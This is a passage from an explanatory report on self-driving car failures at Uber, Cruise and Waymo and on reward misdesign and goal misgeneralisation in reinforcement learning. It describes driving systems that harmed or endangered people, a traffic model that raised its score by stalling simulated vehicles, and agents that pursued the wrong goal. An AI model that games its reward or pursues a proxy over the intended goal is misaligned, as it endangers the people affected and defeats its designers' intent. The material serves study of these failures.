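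The software chose its response partly by the type of object the car had hit and the location of the impact. It would make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. Just before the impact, the woman was so close to the car that the lidars could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, and the software wrongly recorded a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the rule would have let it stay, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane.

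When selecting a response to a collision, Cruise's software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable road user, a category that covers pedestrians and cyclists. The car was therefore already handling the collision as one with a person when it chose to pull over, so a failure to recognise a person does not explain the choice. It pulled over without establishing where that person was.

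Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already moving. One later recalled that you could "see and hear the bumps". The car stopped because of a check for malfunctions. The woman's body was resisting the car's motion, one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software treated the discrepancy as a loss of driving capability. Without that check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

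The true objective after a collision is to prevent further harm. Being out of traffic is a good proxy for this when the main danger comes from other vehicles, but not when somebody is under the car, because moving would endanger them. Suppose that blocking a lane for a minute counts as 1 point of harm and moving with a person underneath counts as 10,000. Waiting is then the better choice whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 1 in 10,000. After a collision with a presumed pedestrian whose position is uncertain, the chance is surely much higher. Koopman recommends that the vehicle wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision, and not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous.

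### Would better perception have been enough?

In Tempe, the specification left out something common on the roads where Uber tested. In San Francisco, the fallback worked in ordinary collisions but not in a very unusual one. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an accident "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

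A sceptic could say that both collisions were simply competence failures, because neither system was pursuing a goal that favoured hitting anyone. If Uber's software had consistently classified the woman as a pedestrian, it might have predicted from her movement alone that she would cross. If Cruise's software had located the impact correctly, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Exponent named the software's failure to locate the impact correctly as the root cause of the dragging, and that is a perception error.

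Changing the assumptions would also have helped, even if the cars had perceived no better. Uber's sensors tracked the woman's position for 5.6 seconds, and software that kept those positions through each change of label could have extrapolated her path. Cruise's car could have misjudged the impact in the same way and still done no further harm if its rule had been to wait. Perception will always fail sometimes, so designers have to decide what the car should do when it is wrong or unsure. That decision depends on how much they value avoiding each kind of error.

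Some of the car's behaviour also involved no perception error. Uber had designed the software to slow the car gently, instead of braking fully, once it determined that it could not avoid a collision. Almost anyone would prefer a slower impact to a faster one, so by that measure the system did not pursue the goal people intended. Uber could argue that the system's own response mattered less because an attentive operator was supposed to intervene. But five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the videos that would have shown whether operators were watching the road.

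Cruise's car provides an even clearer example from before anyone was hurt. While the woman was walking across its lane, the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct. But California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to exercise due care and to slow down or take other action to protect them, and Koopman argues that accelerating was inconsistent with this law. Slowing down leaves room for surprises and spares the pedestrian from having a car speed up towards them. Two weeks after the collision, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It had received two crash reports and found two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

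At least as the crashes unfolded, neither injury would therefore have happened without a competence failure. But these failures do not fully explain the injuries, because the designers' priorities determined how much harm a perception error could do.

### What the companies and regulators changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. Uber then changed its software so that it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing at any point on the road, and so that it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and kept Volvo's own braking system switched on.

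In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. Because the simulation combined better classification with the new rules, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

In December 2018 Uber resumed testing in a much narrower ODD, a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, with two operators in each car. It reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but only at these lower speeds, so the result is little evidence of what would happen at 45 mph. In December 2020 Uber announced it was selling the division to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

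The NTSB also criticised the regulators. Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests, and developers could choose whether to send NHTSA a safety self-assessment. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make these assessments compulsory and evaluate them, and that Arizona require developers to apply for permission to test and submit a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators.

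California already had a permit system, and on 24 October 2023 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). In its order, the DMV said that Cruise's vehicles might be unable to respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. It also accused the company of failing to disclose the pull-over. The DMV said that the video it saw the day after the crash ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise employees told the law firm Quinn Emanuel that they had played, or tried to play, the full video over a poor internet connection. The firm could not establish conclusively which version the officials had seen, but it found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings and that nobody at the DMV meeting pointed it out.

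In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because a car might pull over when that was, in the wording NHTSA published, "not the desired post-collision response", for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground.

Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives, cancelled its expansion plans and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business and concentrate on driver assistance for privately owned cars.

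## Reward functions for driving and what they imply in new situations

Engineers at Uber and Cruise wrote many of their cars' priorities as explicit rules, such as a one-second delay before emergency braking. In reinforcement learning, engineers instead write a scoring formula called a reward function. A program called the agent then learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, which behaviour scores well. Engineers don't have to specify what the car should do in each situation, but the formula ranks every outcome the car could encounter, including those they never thought about.

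The agent learns in small time steps. At each step it observes the state of the road, takes an action such as braking, and receives a number, the reward. The return of a drive is the sum of its rewards:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to raise the average return (the total reward from a drive). The reward function is a proxy for the true objective. Because the return adds rewards and penalties together, many small rewards can outweigh one large penalty.

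In 2018, Isele and colleagues trained a simulated car to cross a junction. Their reward function deducted 0.01 points for every 0.2-second step and 10 points for a collision, and added 1 point for reaching the other side. Each term looks sensible, but it is hard to tell from reading them how much crash risk the combination allows.

### Eight checks on published reward functions

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including the one by Isele and colleagues. They studied ten closely and developed eight sanity checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first four is flawed, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

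| Check | Problem | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving instead of for results | At least 13 of 19 publications used shaping |
| Preference order | A clearly worse drive scores higher | 7 of 9 reward functions |
| Indifference point | Driving pays even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 reward functions |
| Learnable loophole | Unwanted behaviour earns points | No catastrophic cases, but one racing agent kept to the centre of the track at the expense of better lines |
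| Missing attribute | Something people care about has no effect on the score | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Redundant attribute | The same outcome counts twice | No count; separate penalties for collisions and repairs are an example |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the weights until the agent behaves acceptably | All 8 publications whose authors described their process |
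| Incomplete description | Readers cannot reconstruct the learning problem | 9 of 10 publications |

Reward shaping gives the agent points for behaviour that usually helps, such as staying in the middle of the lane, so that it gets feedback long before it can complete a drive. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged, but none of the closely studied papers that used shaping discussed this guarantee. One reward function deducted points for every lane change. That would penalise the car in the first section's motorway example for moving over to give the stranded driver more room.

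To check whether reward functions rank outcomes as people would, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They presume anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison scored the crash higher. The reward function published with the driving simulator CARLA adds 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for wrecking the car, plus 2 points for leaving the lane. On a 1 km route, the crash scores about 501 points and the parked car scores 0.

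### The crash rate at which driving and staying put score the same

The junction-crossing function is one of the two that score the parked car higher. For these two, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying put have the same expected return. They assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and covers 20 m, and that a car that stays put does so until the 20-second time limit. The three returns are:

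- successful crossing: 20 steps × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8
- crash halfway: 10 steps × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1
- staying put: 100 steps × (−0.01) = −1

Let p be the probability of success at which trying to cross is worth the same as staying put. Then

p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × (−10.1) = −1

p = 9.1 / 10.9 ≈ 0.835

Crossing therefore scores better as long as fewer than about one attempt in six ends in a crash. At break-even, there are 0.835 / 0.165 ≈ 5.06 successful crossings per crash. Adding half a crossing for the crash and multiplying by 20 m gives one collision every 111 m.

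The strictest of the nine functions breaks even at one collision per 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would have a collision roughly every 2,000 km, so the function's break-even crash rate is about 2,000 times as high. To match even that driver's crash rate, the junction-crossing function would have to break even at one crash per 100,000 successful crossings. Each success is worth 1.8 points more than staying put, so the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 points instead of 10. The comparison is somewhat unfair because junctions are more dangerous per kilometre than most roads, but that can hardly account for a gap this large.

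The risk a reward function implies can also change with conditions, even if its weights stay the same. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20 at junctions where obstacles blocked the car's view, so staying put loses 3 points. If a successful crossing still takes four seconds, p falls to 7.1 / 10.9 ≈ 0.65, and crossing scores better even if a third of attempts end in a crash. The same reward function therefore favours more risk at junctions where the car can see less.

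Researchers have a practical reason to keep collision penalties low, since an untrained system penalized heavily for every crash may learn to stand still. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start training from a reasonably good policy, or decide on the true penalty first and phase it in as the driving improves. Their figures are estimates that depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine reward functions was for a racing game. They examined research systems, so the results do not measure how commercial robotaxis drive.

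Some goals are hard to express as a score, so better weights would not solve every problem. If a car earns points in proportion to its progress, a taxi service that cancels half its trips scores the same as one that always drops passengers off halfway. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. For the risk of death, designers could use the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which was $11.6 million in 2020.

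Similar reward functions remain in use. The one in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds points for progress and speed and deducts them for crashes and for distance from the lane centre. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls sparse or poorly shaped rewards a pervasive limitation of the field. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) argues that combining all the goals into one number loses their order of priority, and proposes ranking them instead. Loopholes also persist. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), an early version of a traffic model raised its score for speed by making most of the simulated vehicles stall.

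### Treating a reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers will make mistakes. Its method treats a designer's reward function as evidence about the true objective, and as reliable only in the environments the designer had in mind, which are in effect the reward function's operational design domain.

In one example, a designer builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to encounter dirt and grass, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. After deployment, the robot encounters lava. Her reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows the function literally drives straight in.

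The method describes each route by its features, such as the number of squares of each terrain it crosses. The reward for a route is a weighted sum of these features. If w̃ stands for the weights the designer wrote and M̃ for the training environment, the probability that another set of weights, w, is what she really wanted is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w)

Here φ̃ is the average list of features on the routes a robot would take in training if it followed the designer's weights. P(w) is how plausible w was before anyone saw her reward function, and β is her assumed skill at writing one. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function she could have written. Under this formula, w is a likely true objective if the designer's reward leads to behaviour that scores well under w in the training environment, compared with the behaviour other rewards would have produced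 there.

No route in the training environment crosses lava, so any weight on lava is multiplied by zero, both in φ̃ and in the alternatives that make up Z(w). The designer's reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and a heavy penalty for it remains as plausible as it was before she wrote the reward.

The robot then plans cautiously by sampling several plausible sets of weights and choosing the route with the highest worst-case score. Suppose a short route takes 6 steps and crosses one square of unknown terrain, while a detour takes 10 steps. Each step loses 1 point, and the unknown square could be worth −100, 0 or +100 points with equal probability. On average the short route scores −6 and the detour −10, so a robot that maximises the average crosses the square. In the worst case the short route scores −106, so the cautious robot takes the detour. This saves the robot if the square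 is lava, but scores 104 points less than the short route if the square is worth +100. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, noting that the robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold".

They tested the method in a simulated grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. The robot reliably avoided lava both when its sensors identified each terrain directly and when it had only raw sensor readings. But all the methods did much worse when a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target labelled the terrain first, because it could label lava as the target. Uncertainty about the goal helped little once the perception system had confidently misidentified the terrain.

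A cautious robot also needs a safe default action. In one version of the method, the robot tends to stay where it is when its estimates of the reward vary widely, which works on a grid but not in a motorway lane with moving traffic.

Asking the designer can reduce the need for caution. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues had the system ask designers to compare pairs of reward functions. This approach substantially outperformed the original method in new environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment, then combines the rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies worst-case reasoning to training itself, using the worst true reward that still correlates with the proxy.

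### When skill carries over but the goal does not

Even a correct reward function does not guarantee that an agent will learn the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

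The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent kept going through it all 114 times it got there. It had apparently learned to move right, which in training always led to the coin.

In a second experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

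Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The CoinRun agent scored badly on a correct reward function, whereas an agent that exploits flaws like those Knox and colleagues found scores well on the flawed function.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from a loss of competence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a competence failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent navigated as skilfully as before but followed the partner and incurred repeated penalties. Its goal no longer matched the intended one, and it did worse than an agent moving at random.

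Better planning should help an agent that gets stuck, but as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out, it can make an agent with the wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively. A car trained only in traffic where other drivers always stop for pedestrians could learn to stop whenever the car ahead stops. It would pass every test on those streets, but on an empty street it might drive smoothly past someone waiting to cross.

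More varied training can prevent this. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. But the researchers knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues stress that it is hard to anticipate every relevant difference before deployment, because much of the world stays constant during training and nobody thinks to vary it.

### Newer evidence, including from driving

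Research since 2025 has examined whether designers can predict or prevent goal misgeneralisation. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them 276 different pairs of objects. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, and these scores predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often with 89.73% accuracy on pairs not used to calculate them. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences even in situations their training had not covered.

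These agents tended to follow shape more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem, so a designer cannot assume that agents will always follow one kind of feature. Goals from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal. If the same holds for driving, a policy retrained for a wider ODD could keep its old goals, although mazes are weak evidence for that.

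*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable score in an environment and the agent's own score. Ordinary training maximises the average score, which failures in rare environments hardly affect. Under minimax training, a level in which the agent runs past the coin matters however rare it is. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur under the ordinary objective but not under minimax regret. In grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, although they did not always find the ideal policy. Designers would still have to include the relevant environments among those the training can generate.

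*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) shows that a driving reward that suits one kind of test can fail in another. A planner trained with a reward for each planned trajectory succeeded in 78.1% of 180 simulated events, compared with 82.2% for the released model it was meant to improve. A car replans many times as it drives, and this planner repeated the same small error each time. Another training scheme, which updated the car's position after each plan, raised the success rate to 95.2%.

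In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether six released driving policies respond to pedestrians. They took 246 real scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path, erased the pedestrian from the images, and compared each policy's plans with and without the person. They ran every scene at the recorded speed and at 4 and 8 m/s. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the person would be. They counted a response as genuine avoidance if restoring the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance. This happened in only 15 of the 787 cases (1.9%).

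A benchmark score can hide this. On another set of scenes, one policy typically planned to travel only half as far as the human driver had, and a car that plans to cover so little distance seldom comes near anyone. Unfamiliar conditions cannot be the whole explanation either, because the 246 scenes resembled the training data of five of the six policies.

In this test, the policies planned 2.5 seconds ahead and never carried out their plans, so a real car might have braked later. A separate detector found the pedestrian in every original image, so the person was visible, but the test does not show whether the policies failed because they lacked competence or because they had the wrong priorities. Imitating human drivers is itself a proxy, and policies that learn this way can also pick up on things that merely accompany good driving. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes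 such shortcuts as an open problem and says it is unclear whether driving models that use language score better because they reason about causes or because they have found new shortcuts.

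## Robotaxis on freeways, 2025 to 2026

In the maze and video-game experiments, researchers changed an agent's surroundings to see whether it would still pursue the intended goal. A robotaxi company makes a similar change when it opens service on a new kind of road, but its passengers and other road users bear the risk. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. Within about a year it had stopped those rides nationwide twice, both times after its cars drove into lanes closed for construction.

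### Adding freeways to the operational design domain

Freeways lack some of the difficulties of city driving, such as crosswalks and traffic lights. In an operational design domain (ODD) written as a table, Waymo's expansion to freeways would add one value to the road-type row and raise the limit in the speed row.

However, the higher speed makes the remaining problems harder. A car braking at a moderate 4 m/s² needs about 16 m to stop from 25 mph and about 122 m from 70 mph. If its software recognises a row of cones from 50 m away, the car can stop comfortably on a city street. On a freeway it would still be travelling at about 54 mph when it reached the cones. A recognition distance that is long enough for the old ODD can therefore be too short for the wider one, even if the cones look the same.

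Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) says Waymo expands its service in steps, including closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Waymo first offered public freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles (CyberGuy, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*), then in Miami and Austin. These are five of Waymo's 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), while Paoletto puts the total at 15 cities.

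CyberGuy points out that freeways are predictable by design but construction zones are not. A closure can turn a familiar ramp into a dead end overnight, and the car's map may still show it as open. Testers can learn how a car handles closures only by encountering or staging them, and crews don't lay out every closure the same way.

### Thirteen entries into construction zones

Waymo described its first set of failures in a recall filing to NHTSA. The amended filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 times that Waymo robotaxis entered freeway construction zones.

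On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a planned ramp closure and into a construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the entries on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of and response to closures.

On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into construction lanes. Elliot Slade, who was riding in one with his fiancée, told a local television station that the car accelerated to 70 mph towards what looked like trucks and police, and that nobody answered when they tried to get help (The Washington Times, 2026). The car eventually stopped in a residential neighbourhood, where a Waymo representative called them.

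The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until Waymo had identified and addressed the root causes. On 8 June the company's Safety Board decided on a recall, which covered only the 3,871 fifth-generation automated driving systems that could drive on freeways without a person. The defect was therefore tied to the ODD, since a car that never drives on a freeway cannot enter a freeway construction zone.

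The 13 entries happened on only three days. A human driver may correctly read a sign that the previous driver misread, but cars in a fleet run much the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same. This makes a quick response valuable. The committee's review began nine days after the first entry, by which time five more cars had made the same mistake.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and finished by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and enabled more remote assistance for cars that entered a zone anyway.

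The company began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to the NHTSA filing. News reports date the return about a month later. Holt (2026), in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*, described it as just beginning on 29 July. Both dates would fit if the return was gradual and reached most passengers only in July.

### A wrong priority, a missed closure, or both

Waymo left the filing's field for the cause of the defect blank, but gave an explanation in the description of the defect and again in the account of 18 May. Waymo wrote that the system was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

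The first half of this explanation describes situations in which the system's priorities did not match people's. A car could detect that a lane is closed and enter it anyway because its software gives more weight to avoiding something else, such as a truck merging alongside. Most people would want the car to drive between the cones if the only alternative were a certain crash. But by using the word "inappropriately," Waymo concedes that the system gave these other hazards too much weight compared with the danger of a construction zone, where people may be working on foot.

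The second half describes a competence failure. A car with good priorities may still drive into a closed lane because it mistakes the lane for an open one.

An invented example shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose the software compares the expected penalties of entering a lane and of staying out. Let q be the probability it assigns to the lane being closed, C the penalty for entering a closed lane, and H the expected penalty for staying in the open lane beside a merging truck. The car enters the closed lane when

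q × C < H

Let H be 10 points, and suppose the lane really is closed.

| Software | q | C | q × C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong priority | 1 | 5 | 5 | Enters |
| Missed closure | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | Enters |
| Some of both | 0.25 | 20 | 5 | Enters |
| Neither fault | 1 | 100 | 100 | Stays out |

The first three cars behave identically. An entry shows only that the product was below 10, not which of the two numbers was too low.

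Distinguishing a failure to recognise signs from a wrong priority requires a record of what the software had detected. For the Tempe crash, the accident investigators published the software's classification of the pedestrian at each moment. A similar record for 18 May would show whether each car had marked the lane as closed before entering it, but the filing contains none. It attributes the six Phoenix entries to a failure to recognise signs. For the seven Bay Area entries, it joins the two causes with "and/or", which, taken literally, means that a wrong priority could have contributed to any number of them, from none to all seven. The filing also mentions "other events" that the committee considered, but does not describe them.

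Waymo's remedy is better evidence that the priority problem was real, because the company would have had little reason to change the weight given to construction zones if recognition had been the only fault. But the same update also changed recognition, so the cars' later performance cannot show how much each fault had contributed. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash had the same limitation.

Avoiding another hazard could explain why a car enters a closed lane, but it hardly explains why the car would then accelerate to 70 mph, as in Slade's account. Perhaps the car had still not detected the construction zone, or perhaps it had detected signs of one but its software gave too little weight to slowing down when the evidence was uncertain. The June rule about slowing down in a possible construction zone, like Cruise's pull-over, is a design choice about what a car does when its perception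 is uncertain.

The right repair also depends on the cause. In the example, perfect recognition would not help the first car, because it would still lose only 5 points by entering. Raising the penalty could help the second car, but C would have to exceed 200 points. With that setting, the car would stay out of any lane to which it assigned more than a 1-in-20 chance of being closed. It might also brake or swerve because of a stray cone beside an open lane, which at freeway speed would endanger the people behind it. Uber delayed its emergency braking because of the same kind of false alarm.

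### The autumn incidents

After the June update, eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones.

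California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gives a different date for an incident with three cars, saying they entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Either two groups of three cars made this mistake within five days, or one of the dates is wrong. The date matters because the latest update came after 5 November, so only an entry on 9 November would show that the update was not enough.

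The recall documents list 13 entries in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. These totals cannot show whether the software had improved, because freeway mileage may have differed greatly between the two periods.

On 6 November, the California Highway Patrol was conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, with patrol cars driving slowly ahead of the traffic to hold it back. A Waymo car tried to overtake the patrol cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way, Rivers reports. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

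The slow vehicles were signalling an instruction to everyone behind them, unlike the slow vehicles that passengers usually want their car to overtake. The car may have failed to recognise the instruction, or recognised it and given it too little weight. A video taken from outside the car cannot show which. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and a traffic break on an open stretch of freeway would not meet that condition.

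### California's order and the national pause

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in California. It called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" to public safety because its vehicles had repeatedly entered zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. A DMV spokesman told KQED that the incidents had occurred despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the entries of 18 May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

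The order became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had also suspended driverless freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other markets. According to Potter, it continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Its driverless cars kept running on city streets.

According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must show the DMV that its cars recognise and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain before it can resume freeway service in California. The DMV will then decide whether to lift the restriction. It has given no timetable.

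In principle, this condition covers both causes in Waymo's June filing. A car that detected a closure and drove in anyway would not have responded safely. The DMV also treats construction zones as something a freeway car must handle inside its ODD. As with jaywalkers in Tempe, Waymo could not solve the problem by writing "no closed lanes" into the ODD, because the car would still have to recognise a closed lane to stay out of it.

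Waymo filed two more recalls with NHTSA on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and covers more vehicles than the recall in June.

| | June recall (26E035) | November recall (26E086) |
|---|---|---|
| Number recalled | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| Driving system | Fifth generation | Fifth and sixth generations |
| Entries listed | 13, from 11 April to 18 May | 11, from 1 October to 9 November |
| Interim measure | No driverless freeway driving | No driverless freeway driving |
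| Software remedy | Installed from 16 to 29 June | Unfinished in late November |

The June filing mentioned a wrong priority, but the later one, as quoted by Wilkins, refers to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The June update may have corrected the priority and left a recognition problem, but "failing to avoid" could also describe a car that recognised a closure and gave it too little weight.

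The other recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand at intersections. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the software update for this problem on 6 November.

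### Waymo's reply

Waymo says the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall caused no collisions or injuries. It called them "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports, and described the two recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety. In June it had called construction zones an "area of improvement", according to *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. The company also says its cars have fewer injury-causing crashes overall than comparable human drivers.

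The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the entries were safe. If one entry in ten led to a collision, there would still be about a 31% chance of seeing none in 11 entries. Even this calculation assumes the entries were independent, but three of them happened on the same day and probably had a common cause.

The incidents are also hard to call isolated, since they continued after two rounds of restrictions and two software updates. But Waymo reported the entries itself, and it stopped freeway service in states that the California order did not cover. A company that cared only about keeping its cars on the road would probably have been slower to do either.

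### Withdrawing from freeways as a safety measure

Waymo narrowed the ODD while it was developing the June software. It "modified the scope of vehicle operations to restrict freeway driving", according to NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo had also limited where its cars could drive after a problem with flooded roads earlier in the year.

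Waymo does not need to diagnose the fault for this measure to work. A car that stays off freeways cannot enter a freeway construction zone, whether the fault is a wrong priority, poor recognition or both. Waymo can also act quickly because it owns the whole fleet and does not have to ask thousands of owners to visit a dealer.

Waymo withdrew from all freeways, although only a small part of the network is under construction at any time. Excluding just the construction zones would have been less disruptive, but it would have worked only if the cars reliably recognised the zones. Freeways are much easier to exclude because they are on the map and don't move. Crews announce some closures in advance, and Waymo can route cars around those it knows about, but this fails when a closure is missing from the company's information or the crew sets it up differently from the plan.

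Withdrawal has drawbacks too. Passengers face longer trips, and the cars spend more time on streets with pedestrians, cyclists and junctions, so some of the risk may move there. Narrowing the ODD also does not change the software's priorities. A car that gives too little weight to a closed lane on a freeway might do the same beside roadworks on a city street, where the lower speed would make the mistake less dangerous but people may be closer.

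At least two parties can impose such a restriction. The company can act first, as Waymo's committee did within a day of the Bay Area entries in May, weeks before NHTSA acknowledged the recall. A state can also impose one if the company needs its permission to operate. California's DMV used its power over Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits to bar the company from one type of road, but let its service continue on others. In 2023, the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether.

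In both freeway recalls, Waymo decided to conduct the recall and notified NHTSA. The June letter requires eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones, but Waymo itself imposed the restriction on freeway driving that the letter describes.

A voluntary restriction differs from an order mainly in who decides when it ends. After the May entries, Waymo evaluated its own remedy and began returning to freeways in just over five weeks. In California, the DMV must now accept the evidence before Waymo can return.

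## School buses, floods and failed traffic signals

Waymo could exclude freeways from its operational design domain (ODD) because they are on the map. Some of its problems on city streets began with events that no map shows in advance: a school bus letting children on or off, a flash flood, and a power cut that switched off traffic signals. All three happened in cities where Waymo was already running driverless cars.

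An ODD that lists roads, speeds and weather does not exclude such events. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, illegally passed a stopped school bus. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was driving in daylight and clear weather on a dry, five-lane street with a 35 mph limit. These are about the easiest conditions a robotaxi meets. The bus changed what the car was supposed to do there, which an ODD does not specify.

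### A rule about staying out of the way

Texas drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, because children may be crossing the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed in December for 3,067 driving systems, describes Waymo cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then set off again while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

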